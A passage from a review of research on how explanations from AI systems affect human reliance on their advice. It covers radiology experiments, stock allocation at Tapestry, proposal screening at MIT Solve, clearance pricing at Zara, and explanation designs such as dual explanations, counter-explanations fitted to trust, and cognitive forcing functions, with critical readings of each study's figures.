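Explanations did not reduce overreliance in Vered and colleagues' simulated radiology task. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (npj Digital Medicine, 2026), reports a more favourable result. The researchers asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 real patients, each from a short description and one or two scans. The radiologists typed in their diagnoses instead of choosing from a list.

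One group of 24 participants worked without AI. The others saw advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats. The short answer gave a single diagnosis with little or no reasoning. The list gave five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, each with a brief justification, like a doctor's differential diagnosis. The step-by-step explanation gave one diagnosis and the reasoning that led to it.

| Format | Radiologists | Average words | AI's own accuracy | Gain over no AI, in points |
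|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 24 | 63 | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) |
| List of five | 30 | 209 | 65% for the first diagnosis, 80% for the list | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) |
| Step by step | 23 | 189 | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) |

Radiologists given the step-by-step explanation were 7.2 points more accurate than those given the short answer and 9.7 points more accurate than those given the list. Both differences were significant. The list and the step-by-step explanation were about equally long, so length cannot explain the 9.7-point difference.

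Spitzer and colleagues believe that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists recognise the AI's errors. The rates at which radiologists followed the AI only partly support this. The paper separates cases in which the explanation itself was correct from those in which it contained mistakes.

| Format | Correct diagnosis, correct explanation | Correct diagnosis, flawed explanation | Wrong diagnosis, correct explanation | Wrong diagnosis, flawed explanation |
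|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 90.1% | 81.2% | 25.0% | 30.6% |
| List of five | 87.7% | 75.0% | 63.3% | 80.0% |
| Step by step | 90.8% | 94.0% | No such cases | 30.4% |

Radiologists accepted far fewer wrong diagnoses with the step-by-step explanation than with the list, but about as many as with the short answer. They followed about 30% of wrong diagnoses after reading the step-by-step explanation, with its 189 words of reasoning, and between 25% and 31% after reading the short answer, which had 63 words and hardly any reasoning. Compared with the short answer, the extra detail neither reduced nor increased automation bias.

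The advantage over the short answer must therefore come from something else. Radiologists followed more of the correct diagnoses, especially when the explanation contained a mistake. The AI was also right in one more case out of every 20 when it reasoned step by step. Because the answers were open-ended, radiologists who rejected a wrong diagnosis may also have found the right one more often.

The researchers checked whether differences in the AI's accuracy between formats explained the result. The step-by-step format still did better after they adjusted for whether each diagnosis and explanation was correct, but it had no significant advantage when they kept only cases in which all three formats were right or all three were wrong. Accuracy in those cases was 94% with the step-by-step format, 96% with the list and 90% with the short answer. This second check excludes the cases where the format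 may have mattered most, so it doesn't refute the main finding. Another check adjusted for the radiologists' experience and other characteristics, but it is hard to interpret because the paper gives identical figures for two different comparisons.

#### Why the list did badly

The clinicians in Bussone and colleagues' study had asked for other possible diagnoses to help them assess the system's suggestion. But in the radiology experiment, participants accepted wrong diagnoses most often when they saw such a list. This result also seems to conflict with the law-school experiment by Cohen and colleagues, in which explanations that covered every option helped students.

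One difference is that the law-school questions always included the right answer among the options, whereas the AI's list left out the right diagnosis in 4 of the 20 cases. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so radiologists stop considering others. They draw on research in which people shown a diagram of possible faults failed to notice that some were missing.

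Omission alone does not explain the result, however. In three other cases, the right diagnosis was on the list but not at the top. The AI's first diagnosis was also wrong more often with the list (seven cases) than with the short answer (five) or step-by-step reasoning (four). Some of the extra errors may have been easier to accept. For a woman with cancer that had spread from her eye, the list began with "metastatic carcinoma", but the correct answer was a melanoma of the eye. A radiologist could well write something similar without being misled by the format. A better test would give every group the same wrong diagnoses and vary only the reasoning.

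The radiologists rated all the formats as about equally helpful. In every group, they were less accurate on average than the AI alone.

### Advice before or after a first judgement

Xu and colleagues also varied when people saw the AI's advice. Some made a diagnosis, saw the advice and then decided again. Others saw the advice before their first diagnosis, then reconsidered with the advice hidden. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the two orders for either laypeople or physicians.

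The paper nevertheless says that seeing the advice first led to worse outcomes when the AI was wrong, and recommends that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see it. The evidence is the share of deferential participants. Among laypeople, this share averaged 8.4 points higher when the advice came first, but the difference was not significant after adjustment. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 points, in the group with written explanations. These groups are small, and the classification has the problems described above, so the result justifies further research but not yet a general rule.

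Asking physicians for a first diagnosis could also reduce the benefit of AI advice. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions improved physicians' accuracy significantly when they came before a first hypothesis, but hardly at all when they came afterwards. Physicians who have made up their minds may resist correct advice as well as wrong advice. Whether delaying the advice is worthwhile would then depend on how accurate the AI is.

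### What expertise changes

Experience seems to reduce automation bias, though the size of the effect varies widely. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms for signs of cancer. The radiologists saw a suggested rating for each mammogram, which they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the system credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

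| Experience | Correct ratings with right suggestion | Correct ratings with wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Novice radiologists performed almost as well as experts when the suggestions were right. The experts did clearly better only when the suggestions were wrong, and even then the most experienced radiologists lost 37 points. They were working in their own specialty, so it is hard to believe that primary care physicians are nearly immune to wrong advice about skin disease.

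Results from other studies fall between these. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians diagnosed 62.5% of cases correctly when an AI's suggestion was right and 40.0% when it was wrong, and trainees relied on it differently from fully trained clinicians. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a 2026 pilot study of mostly nurses, found that participants trusted wrong recommendations less than correct ones on average but still accepted half of the wrong ones. The paper contrasts this with Küper and colleagues' study of 223 dermatologists, who followed correct advice more than wrong advice but relied on the AI little overall, so their main risk may have been rejecting good advice.

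Resisting an AI system's errors and using its explanations are different skills. There is little sign that explanations help experts more than novices, as they should if experts could use the detail to find errors that novices miss. The neurosurgeons gained nothing measurable from highlighted regions, and hospital clinicians who knew where to look for pneumonia followed a model that based its predictions on bones. The radiologists with step-by-step explanations did better than those without AI, whether they were generalists or specialists working on cases in their own field, so the format's usefulness did not depend on specialist knowledge.

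A likely reason is that experts can often judge the diagnosis directly. When they cannot, a fluent list of findings may not help them decide whether it is correct. Xu and colleagues similarly suggest that physicians use an explanation to check a diagnosis they already have in mind, while laypeople use it to form one. Their experiment did not observe this process, but it would explain why the same written explanations affected the two groups so differently.

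### What written cases leave out

All of these experiments used images or written cases, and participants could not examine a patient. *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, a 2026 study of how physicians learn from evidence against an AI's suggestions, points out that clinicians normally draw on several sources of information, including a patient's history, other illnesses and how the disease has developed. They also choose from more than two actions. In a clinic, a doctor who doubts an AI's diagnosis can ask another question, order a test or wait a few days.

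Explanations could be more useful to a doctor who has the patient in the room. If an explanation mentions an irregular border, a layperson can only look at the same photograph again, but the doctor can ask whether the mole has changed, examine the skin around it or take a sample. Detail that points to missing information might then lead the doctor to make a check that isn't possible with a written case.

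Clinical work also makes checking harder, because a radiologist has other scans waiting, while participants in Spitzer and colleagues' study had no time limit. The AI was also wrong unusually often, as in the simulated control tasks, and Bussone and colleagues warned participants that their system could make mistakes. The frequent errors and the warning may have made clinicians more alert than they would be at work.

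The consequences of a mistake also differ, because a wrong answer in an experiment harms nobody and the radiologists' pay did not depend on how well they did. Real responsibility for a patient could make clinicians check more thoroughly, or it could make them reluctant to overrule the system, because they would later have to explain why they ignored its warning. Researchers would have to observe radiologists at work, rather than give them written cases, to learn which happens more often.

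Few studies of medical AI have examined this question. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support*, a systematic review of AI for scans taken at the patient's side, found that 15 of 20 studies did not mention explanations. Only two showed them to the clinicians who used the system, and none tested whether explanations changed a clinical decision.

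## Field experiments and systems in use

Researchers who study AI systems in use can observe people who have real responsibility for the result, which is missing from studies that use written cases. They can also observe the effect of habit. Employees have often made the same kind of decision another way for years and may ignore the system.

In a workplace, researchers often can't tell whether a particular recommendation was correct. When a shop sells out of a handbag, for example, nobody learns how many more it could have sold. Field studies therefore tend to report how often employees followed the advice and what happened to average sales or quality, but not how often employees followed correct advice and how often they followed wrong advice. Companies may also change a display for everyone instead of assigning it at random, which makes its effect harder to isolate.

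### Stock allocation at Tapestry

The best-known case of employees rejecting advice because they could understand it comes from Tapestry, the fashion company that owns Coach and Kate Spade. In *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance*, DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022) studied Tapestry's allocators, the employees who decide how many of each product to send to each shop. The allocators received recommendations from two algorithms.

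Brown describes the design in *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*, a summary from the MIT Sloan School of Management. Half of the recommendations came from a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales, a rule that allocators could understand. The other half came from a machine learning model that used 16 weeks of sales along with information such as promotions and holidays. Allocators could not see how this model reached its numbers. Both algorithms made recommendations that conflicted with the allocators' first judgements.

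When allocators felt very uncertain about demand, they accepted the opaque model's recommendations more often than those of the simple average, and they performed better with the opaque model. DeStefano and colleagues had expected the opposite, based on earlier research on interpretable algorithms. To find out why, they held 31 interviews with 14 employees (ten decision makers, two managers and two developers of the algorithms).

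The interviews led the researchers to the idea of overconfident troubleshooting, in which people reject an interpretable algorithm's recommendation because they overestimate how well they understand the processes behind it. When the simple average produced a surprising number, allocators tried to work out where it had come from. They often made up a story that connected the sales figures to the recommendation, decided that the algorithm had gone wrong, and overruled it. They couldn't troubleshoot the opaque model this way because they couldn't see how it worked.

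Another difference that emerged in the interviews was that allocators knew respected colleagues had helped to develop and test the opaque model, which reassured them when they were unsure. DeStefano and colleagues call this "social proofing the algorithm". According to Brown, they attribute the higher acceptance to the combination of peer involvement and the allocators' inability to question the model. The experiment can't show how much each contributed. To separate the two effects, the company could have told only some allocators about their colleagues' role.

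The two algorithms also used different data, so allocators may have been reacting to what the simple average left out. Haubitz and colleagues' forecasting experiment avoids this problem because everyone saw identical forecasts. People still gave the forecasts less weight after learning that they came from a simple average, which makes it more likely that seeing the rule also influenced allocators at Tapestry.

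Neither result shows that a longer explanation makes people disagree. The allocators understood the average because it was simple, and a full explanation of the machine learning model would have been much longer.

### Whether the allocators were mistaken

Brown reports that where the two algorithms performed about equally well, overruling the interpretable one led to more frequent stockouts, fewer items sold and lower revenue. The rejections therefore did harm on average. This evidence comes from real sales and is stronger than a fall in agreement alone.

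However, it doesn't show that allocators couldn't recognise bad recommendations. When most of an algorithm's recommendations are good, people can reject the bad ones more readily than the good ones and still do worse overall. Allocators could also replace a poor recommendation with a worse number of their own, so the average outcome is even weaker evidence of which recommendations they doubted.

Some of their objections may have been reasonable. An average of the last three weeks doesn't reflect a promotion that starts next week, so an allocator who knows about the promotion has good reason to send more stock. Someone who understands the rule can see this gap, whereas a user of the opaque model can't tell whether it has allowed for the promotion. The problem may have been that allocators saw such gaps too often or overcorrected for them.

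It is also unclear whether the allocators overestimated their understanding of the algorithm or their ability to predict what customers would buy. A three-week average is easy to understand, so they may have understood the algorithm well and overestimated only their forecasting. Researchers could test allocators' understanding by asking what the algorithm would recommend if last week's sales had been higher, and test their forecasting by comparing their predictions with later sales.

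Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues studied people who intervened in another firm's algorithmic pricing. They found that interventions can reduce profits, particularly those that looked likely to perform poorly when people made them. The quality of the interventions varied widely, so many can be useful corrections even if interventions lose money on average.

### Screening proposals with and without reasons

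Language models offer written reasons instead of a rule like the one people could follow at Tapestry. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) tested such reasons in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, using real applications to MIT Solve, a programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that funds social enterprises. The researchers randomly picked 48 of the 531 submissions to the programme's 2024 health challenge, and screeners decided whether each one should reach the next round.

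MIT Solve rejects submissions that fail any of its five criteria. Its staff treat three as objective: whether there is at least a prototype, whether the proposal addresses the challenge, and whether it uses technology. The other two, which they treat as matters of judgement, are whether the application is complete, appropriate and intelligible, and whether it is good enough to be worth an outside reviewer's time. The researchers prompted GPT-4 with examples of past decisions to judge each submission on each criterion. It recommended passing 20 of the 48 submissions.

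The screeners were 72 people connected with MIT Solve and 156 students or recent graduates. Each worked in two of three conditions: without AI recommendations, with GPT-4's recommendations alone, or with those recommendations and a short written rationale. Every screener could read each application in full, while a timer counted down from two and a half minutes.

The table shows how often screeners' decisions matched the AI's, calculated from the paper's regression estimates. The "no AI" column shows how often screeners would have agreed with the AI anyway.

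| AI's recommendation | No AI | Recommendation only | Recommendation with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78.0% | 88.4% | 88.4% |
| Reject on an objective criterion | 59.3% | 82.2% | 78.9% |
| Reject on a subjective criterion | 23.7% | 44.0% | 55.5% |

The written reasons clearly affected agreement only for rejections on subjective criteria, where they raised it by 11.5 percentage points. This fits Fok and Weld's view that explanations help people decide well only when they can verify the answer. A screener can check an application for a prototype without the AI's explanation, but nothing in the application settles whether a proposal is "good enough", so a confident explanation can more easily persuade them.

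The effects on rejections did not differ significantly between the experts connected with MIT Solve and the other participants. Clinicians and non-experts also responded similarly to the biased recommendations in Adam and colleagues' hotline experiment.

The low agreement without AI partly reflects different standards. Screeners working alone passed 68% of submissions, while the AI passed 42%, and they said in interviews that people often give an applicant the benefit of the doubt. The AI's pass rate depends on a threshold the researchers describe as somewhat arbitrary. They counted a submission as passing only if GPT-4 scored it at least 75% on every criterion. Following the AI more often therefore meant rejecting more submissions, which would be an improvement only if the extra rejections were correct.

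#### Clicks and overrides

The researchers also recorded most participants' mouse clicks as a rough measure of how closely people examined a submission. When the AI rejected a proposal on objective grounds and gave its reasons, screeners who clicked more were more likely to overrule it. Making about 2.7 times as many clicks was associated with 33% higher odds of passing the proposal, relative to the pattern without AI.

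Lane and colleagues suggest that these screeners scrutinised the AI's reasons and found them inadequate. The screeners may instead have disagreed from the start and searched the application for support for their view. The researchers assigned the display at random, but screeners chose whether to click, so the data fit both accounts.

When the AI rejected a proposal on subjective grounds and screeners saw only its recommendation, they overruled it less often when they clicked more. Lane and colleagues think these screeners looked through the proposal to work out why the AI had rejected it, and that a written reason made this search seem unnecessary. If so, the explanation replaced checking, which resembles Kim and colleagues' finding that people who saw an explanation were less likely to want to ask a follow-up question.

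### The experiment behind the press reports

In September 2026, journalist Heather Wright's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* reported new research in which AI recommendations without explanations improved decisions but written explanations did not. The research is a newer version of Lane and colleagues' paper. Wright describes 228 evaluators who screened MIT Solve submissions under the same three conditions, which matches the paper's total of 72 experts and 156 others. *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a blog post published by the company Okoone a few days earlier, also repeats the paper's agreement rates of 54% without AI and about 75% with it.

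The paper had changed its title in the meantime. Harvard's 2024 listing gives the earlier title for Harvard Business School working paper 25-001, while ESSEC Knowledge's *The Human-AI Oversight Paradox*, a podcast with Charles Ayoubi, one of the researchers, lists the new title under the same number. The press reports therefore don't add a second experiment to the evidence. They also call all 228 participants experienced evaluators, although more than two thirds were students or recent graduates.

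All three versions of the study report that written reasons made people follow the AI more but did not lead to better decisions than a bare recommendation. They differ on whether people given reasons did better than people without AI. In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, screeners given bare recommendations selected better proposals, as rated by outside experts, than those given reasons or those without AI. A conference version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), reports that both groups with AI did better than the group without it. The 2026 version, as Heather Wright quotes it, again reports an improvement only for bare recommendations. The comparison between reasons and no AI seems to depend on how the researchers measured quality, so it deserves less weight than the finding that all three versions share.

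#### Wrong rejections

The newer analyses come closer to measuring automation bias because they compare screeners' decisions with those of an expert panel. Ayoubi says that when the AI rejected a proposal the experts rated highly, screeners who saw only its recommendation overruled it 80% of the time, while those who also saw its reasons overruled it 40% of the time. If so, the rate at which screeners followed these wrong rejections would have risen from 20% to 60%, a larger increase than in any of the online experiments with written explanations.

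The 40-point figure probably rests on very few proposals. Across all 28 proposals that the AI rejected, agreement was about 60% with a bare recommendation and 65% with reasons. If reasons raised agreement by 40 points on the wrong rejections and had no effect on the correct ones, this 5-point average rise implies that about an eighth of the 28 rejections were wrong, which is three or four proposals. The number would be smaller still if reasons also raised agreement with correct rejections, as Okoone's account implies by reporting that fewer weak proposals got through. With so few cases, one or two unusually persuasive explanations could account for much of the effect. The conference version is suitably cautious and states only that explanations "may increase rejection of high-potential unconventional solutions".

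Screeners who saw reasons rejected more proposals, both weak and strong, and the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Whether that is acceptable depends on the purpose. A weak proposal that passes takes up some of a judge's reading time, while a strong one rejected at this stage can't recover in a later round. But MIT Solve can't pass every proposal, because it has limited capacity to review them in later rounds.

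The programme later used an AI tool in its own screening. MIT Solve's *Did AI Get It Right?* explains that the tool sorts applications into "Pass", "Fail" and "To Review", and that a staff member decides the last group. In a process like this, explanations can help staff with applications the tool can't classify confidently, but no one will find a confident mistake without also checking the applications marked "Fail".

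Seeing the basis for a recommendation raised agreement at MIT Solve and lowered it at Tapestry. Differences in what people saw and in their experience may explain this. Tapestry's allocators saw a rule that they could question and compare with the methods they had used for years. Most of the MIT Solve screeners were new to the task, and they read a paragraph of reasons for one conclusion, with little time to look for reasons against it.

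### Clearance prices at Zara

The systems at Tapestry and MIT Solve showed the basis for their recommendations. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023) studied a system whose display changed to show what its recommendations were meant to achieve. At Zara, the Spanish fashion retailer, one manager in each country sets prices during the end-of-season sales, which last about 10 to 12 weeks, and usually revises them weekly. An algorithm recommends prices that should bring in the most revenue, but managers may use others.

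Zara's 2008 trial of the system raised revenue by almost 6%, but managers often ignored the system when the company introduced it more widely in 2010. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca mention similar underreliance at a consumer electronics company, where experts were overruling an inventory system more than 80% of the time after a year.

Data from seven sales campaigns suggest that habit was a large part of why Zara managers departed from the algorithm's price recommendations. Before they had the algorithm, managers set prices mainly by looking at how long the stock would last, and merged price categories to save themselves work. They kept both habits after it was introduced. In countries where Zara owned the shops, each extra week that the stock would take to sell was associated with a 2.3% increase in the probability that a manager would depart from the recommendation, and each additional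 price to set with a 6.8% increase. Franchise managers with more prices to set tended to leave slightly more of the decisions to the algorithm.

Zara then changed the display twice. The first change showed managers the revenue measure that the algorithm was designed to maximise, as feedback on their own prices. It had no significant effect on how often they followed the recommendations. The second added a reference point so that managers could tell whether a value was good or bad. With both changes in place, the rate at which franchise managers followed the recommendations rose by 9.5 percentage points, from 46.4% to about 56%. UCLA Anderson Review reports only a slight increase among managers of Zara's own shops, who had already begun to take the measure into account.

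The extra number alone had no detectable effect, but managers responded once they could interpret it. This is evidence against the idea that the amount of detail is what matters. The display also did not explain how the algorithm had calculated a price. It addressed a different kind of disagreement, which arose because managers were watching stock levels while the algorithm was designed to increase revenue. An allocator at Tapestry who could see the three-week average already agreed with the algorithm's goal but disagreed about how to reach it.

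Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca did not assign the displays at random. They used a difference-in-differences analysis, which compares changes over time between groups and so removes only the trends that the groups share. Franchise managers might have come to trust the system for some other reason during the same years.

Revenue also rose after the changes, which suggests that following the system more often was right on average. The data do not show whether managers became less likely to catch a bad recommendation. As one example of why companies keep a person in charge of prices, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca cite an unsupervised algorithm that priced a textbook at $23 million. A manager would notice an error of that size without an explanation, but a markdown that comes a week too early looks like any other markdown, and a display that makes the system more convincing could make managers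 more likely to accept it.

#### When people ignore advice without disagreeing

When people at work rarely follow an AI system's advice, the reason may have nothing to do with what they think of it. *On the strategic interaction of AI advisors and human managers*, a University of Salzburg summary of a study by Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner, describes hotel managers who received so many price recommendations that they had difficulty acting on them. A manager who leaves last week's price in place hasn't followed the recommendation, but may never have read it.

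This makes field data on disagreement hard to compare with experiments, where participants have to respond to every output. If a new explanation lowers the follow rate in a hotel, managers may be rejecting more recommendations, or they may be spending longer on each one and reviewing fewer. If the rate rises, the explanation may have saved them time. Records of which recommendations managers opened, and whether they chose a different price or left the old one, would help to separate disagreement from neglect.

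### Radiologists who questioned opaque tools

Questioning a system's output at work also takes time and skill, even when the output comes without reasons. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, observed radiologists in three departments of a large US hospital who used AI tools to help diagnose breast and lung cancer and to estimate the age of children's bones. The tools' results often conflicted with a radiologist's first judgement and came without reasons, which left the radiologist less certain than before.

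Radiologists in only one of the three departments regularly used the AI's results in their final judgements. They put effort into what Lebovitz and colleagues call interrogation practices, which are ways of relating the AI's claim to their own knowledge. For example, a radiologist might go back to the scan and ask what could have led the tool to a different conclusion. Radiologists in the other two departments did not do this and did not use the AI's results in their decisions.

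Radiologists who get no explanation may start ignoring a tool altogether, because they are responsible for the diagnosis and have no quick way to resolve a disagreement with it. The experiments with clinicians could hardly show this. Ignoring the tool protects radiologists from its errors, but they also miss its correct warnings. An explanation that made checking quicker could make the tool worth consulting, and so raise agreement for a good reason.

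Lebovitz and colleagues watched people at work and did not vary the explanations, so they can't show that explanations would have had this effect. The departments also used different tools for different diagnoses. Some outputs may have been easier to compare with a scan than others, so the radiologists who questioned the AI may partly have been those who could do so more easily. A record of who engaged with a tool also doesn't establish who was right when a radiologist and the AI disagreed. Establishing who was right would require a later biopsy or follow-up scan for each disputed case, including those in which the radiologist had dismissed the tool's warning and seen no reason to order one.

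## Explanation designs meant to produce selective rejection

Most of the explanations in these studies give reasons for the system's own answer, so anyone who wants to find an error has to work out the case against that answer alone, often with little time or knowledge. Researchers have tried to make this easier by adding opposing arguments, adjusting the explanation to how much the user trusts the system, making people think before they see the advice, and leaving out the system's answer. These designs should make people reject more wrong advice, but they could also make them reject more correct advice.

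### Arguments for and against an answer

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* tested dual explanations, which give reasons an AI's answer might be right and reasons it might be wrong. The reasons against the answer could show people where to look for an error, and the conflict between the two sets of reasons could stop them from treating a fluent argument as proof.

The 125 participants, all high-school graduates, each judged eight answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The researchers wanted problems that participants could follow but probably not solve. Four of the answers were right, and participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

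The study had five groups of 25 participants. One group saw only the answers, from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. Another also saw the model's reasoning trace, the text it generates before it answers, and a third saw a summary of that trace instead. The last two groups saw explanations that a different model wrote afterwards, arguing only for the answer in one group and both for and against it in the other.

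| Version | Accepted when correct | Accepted when wrong | Accuracy | Share of accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 41.9% |
| Summary of trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 43.6% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 43.9% |
| Dual explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% |

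The paper concludes that traces and one-sided explanations persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only dual explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Its figures only partly support this. One-sided explanations increased acceptance of both right and wrong answers, but traces raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 percentage points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. d′, a measure of how well people distinguish right answers from wrong ones, can be calculated from the acceptance rates. It was 0.57 with traces, 0.54 with dual explanations and 0.16 with the answer alone. People who saw dual explanations were therefore more cautious than those who saw traces, but no better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

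The paper also says that traces and one-sided explanations increased "false trust", which it defines as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. But in its table, this share is highest for people who saw no explanation.

With groups of 25, these results are uncertain. Even if every judgement had been independent, two groups' acceptance rates would need to differ by about 14 points to make chance an unlikely explanation. Dual explanations changed each rate by only 7 points compared with the answer alone.

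Dual explanations could be up to twice as long as one-sided ones, since the researchers allowed 250 words for each side. People did not seem to mind the length much. They said the dual explanation helped them understand how the AI reached its answer in 72% of cases, compared with 83% for one-sided explanations and 57% for traces.

An example from the study shows a weakness of the design. The AI had solved an integral correctly, and the argument against its answer was that someone might get a sign wrong or forget to halve the result, though the AI had done neither. A model asked to argue against a correct answer can offer only weak or false objections, and a reader who can't solve the problem may not recognise them as such. This might be why people who said they already knew the answer to a problem judged the AI correctly 80.0% of the time when they saw only its answer and 61.5% when they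 saw a dual explanation. However, these subgroups are small.

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* found the same problem with contrastive explanations, in which ChatGPT argued both that a claim was true and that it was false. One true claim was that only one spacecraft had visited Neptune and that the planet had more than 13 moons. To argue that this was false, ChatGPT counted proposed missions as visits and treated Neptune's 14 moons as a contradiction of "more than 13". A careful reader could dismiss that argument, but a more capable model might argue for the wrong answer more convincingly.

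In the study, 80 online workers, split into five groups of 16, each judged 20 claims. They were right 59% of the time without help, 74% with a one-sided explanation from ChatGPT and 73% with passages from Wikipedia. Reading the passages took about two and a half minutes per claim, compared with one minute for the explanation. ChatGPT's verdicts were right 78% of the time. When they were wrong, people who read its one-sided explanations followed them 65% of the time, so they got only 35% of those claims right, compared with 49% for people without help and 54% for people with passages.

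Contrastive explanations reduced this overreliance, but people who saw them were no more accurate overall than people who read the passages. The contrastive explanations left out ChatGPT's verdict, so the reduction may have come from the opposing argument, the missing verdict or both.

### A second model that disagrees

A language model can write objections to any answer, so an objection alone is not evidence that the answer is wrong. In *Dissenting Explanations*, Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023) took the opposing argument from a second model that disagreed with the main one. They asked 178 online participants to judge whether 20 hotel reviews were real or fake. The main model was right about 12 of them.

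One group saw only the main model's prediction. A second group also saw the words that supported it highlighted. A third group saw this highlighting and then the second model's opposite prediction, with its own supporting words. The fourth group saw the main model's prediction with the words that counted for and against it.

The one-sided highlighting did not increase acceptance of wrong predictions. Adding the second model reduced it significantly, and by more than showing the main model's own evidence on both sides did. People seem to have reacted to the disagreement between the models, not just to having more to read. They reported the least trust in the AI when they saw the second model.

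Reingold and colleagues argue that this was not general distrust, because accuracy did not fall significantly. But the main model was right in 60% of cases, so accuracy would stay the same if acceptance of wrong predictions fell 1.5 times as much as acceptance of correct ones (for example, by 15 points and 10 points). The paper reports accuracy, overreliance and overall agreement, but does not separately test how often people followed correct predictions. The results are therefore compatible with a fairly large rise in underreliance.

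The two models disagreed about all 20 reviews in this experiment, so a disagreement did not indicate that the main model was wrong. The design might work better in practice, because the models disagreed on about 10% of all the test reviews and a system could show the second opinion only in those cases. It would still miss any error that both models made.

### Explanations fitted to the user's trust

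In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) varied the explanation according to how much a person trusted the AI at that moment, because people who already distrust a system may not need more reasons to reject its advice.

Each participant solved 30 problems. Laypeople chose between two answers to school science questions, and doctors chose between four diagnoses for invented patients. Both groups first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer and its stated confidence, and then gave a final answer. After each problem, they learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. The researchers measured reliance when a person's first answer differed from the AI's.

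Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust in it was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

In the adaptive version, people whose trust was 4 or lower saw an explanation supporting the AI's answer. Those whose trust was 9 or 10 saw a counter-explanation, which gave one or two reasons why the answer might be wrong. Depending on the task and the AI, the supporting explanations reduced underreliance at low trust by 13% to 31%, and the counter-explanations reduced overreliance at high trust by 10% to 23%. Decisions became more accurate in both situations.

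Srinivasan and Thomason found that when trust was high, the counter-explanations lowered the sum of the overreliance and underreliance rates by up to 36%. Overreliance fell by at most 23%, so in at least one setting people apparently also accepted more of the correct advice, rather than just becoming more cautious.

Giving everyone the same explanation all the time worked less well. Constant supporting explanations made doctors less accurate than they were with no explanations. When the AI overstated its confidence, constant counter-explanations made people who trusted it highly do worse than they did without them.

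The researchers then tested the adaptive design on 60 laypeople, using a real language model, the small LLaMA-3.1-8B. The model reasoned through each question ten times, and its most common answer became the advice. When a user's trust was high, the system also showed reasoning for the other answer if any of the ten attempts had reached that answer. A counterargument therefore appeared only when the model's attempts conflicted, which makes it more informative than an objection produced on request.

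Overreliance at high trust fell from 56.4% to 42.4%, and underreliance at low trust fell from 65.1% to 44.4%. Accuracy across both extremes rose from 58.4% to 67.8%. The paper does not report both kinds of error at each level of trust for this test, so it is unclear whether users with high trust also rejected more correct advice.

Some of the benefit may have come from extra time. In the earlier experiments, people who saw a supporting explanation had to wait 15 seconds before answering, and those who saw a counter-explanation probably did too. Srinivasan and Thomason found that a ten-second pause with no explanation reduced overreliance when trust was high. Trust changed during the task, after the researchers had assigned people to groups, so the high-trust moments in one group may not be comparable with those in another.

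The design would also be hard to use at work. It requires an estimate of how much the user trusts the AI, and the best attempt to make one from earlier interactions correlated at only 0.51 with people's own ratings. Few workers learn the right answer after every decision. Users might also object to a system that changes its explanations to manage their trust, and Srinivasan and Thomason recommend telling them about this.

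### Judgement before advice

Pauses are one kind of cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts a quick decision and makes people think. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of these functions with 199 online workers. They kept the explanation's content the same and changed only when and how people saw it.

Participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrate with one that was similar in flavour but lower in carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. When it was wrong, it had failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate, so that food was missing from the list of ingredients it displayed. Participants could find the mistake by comparing the list with the photograph.

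In the simple designs, people saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. In the forcing designs, they had to click to see them, make their own choice first, or wait 30 seconds. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the table combines them.

| Outcome | No AI | Simple designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
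| Right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong ingredient | Not applicable | 64% | 48% |
| Right ingredient and best replacement, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |

People followed the AI's wrong ingredient choices 16 points less often with the forcing designs. But when the AI was wrong, people working without it found the right ingredient almost twice as often as people in the forcing designs. An explanation that exposes an error is evidently not enough if people have already settled on the AI's answer.

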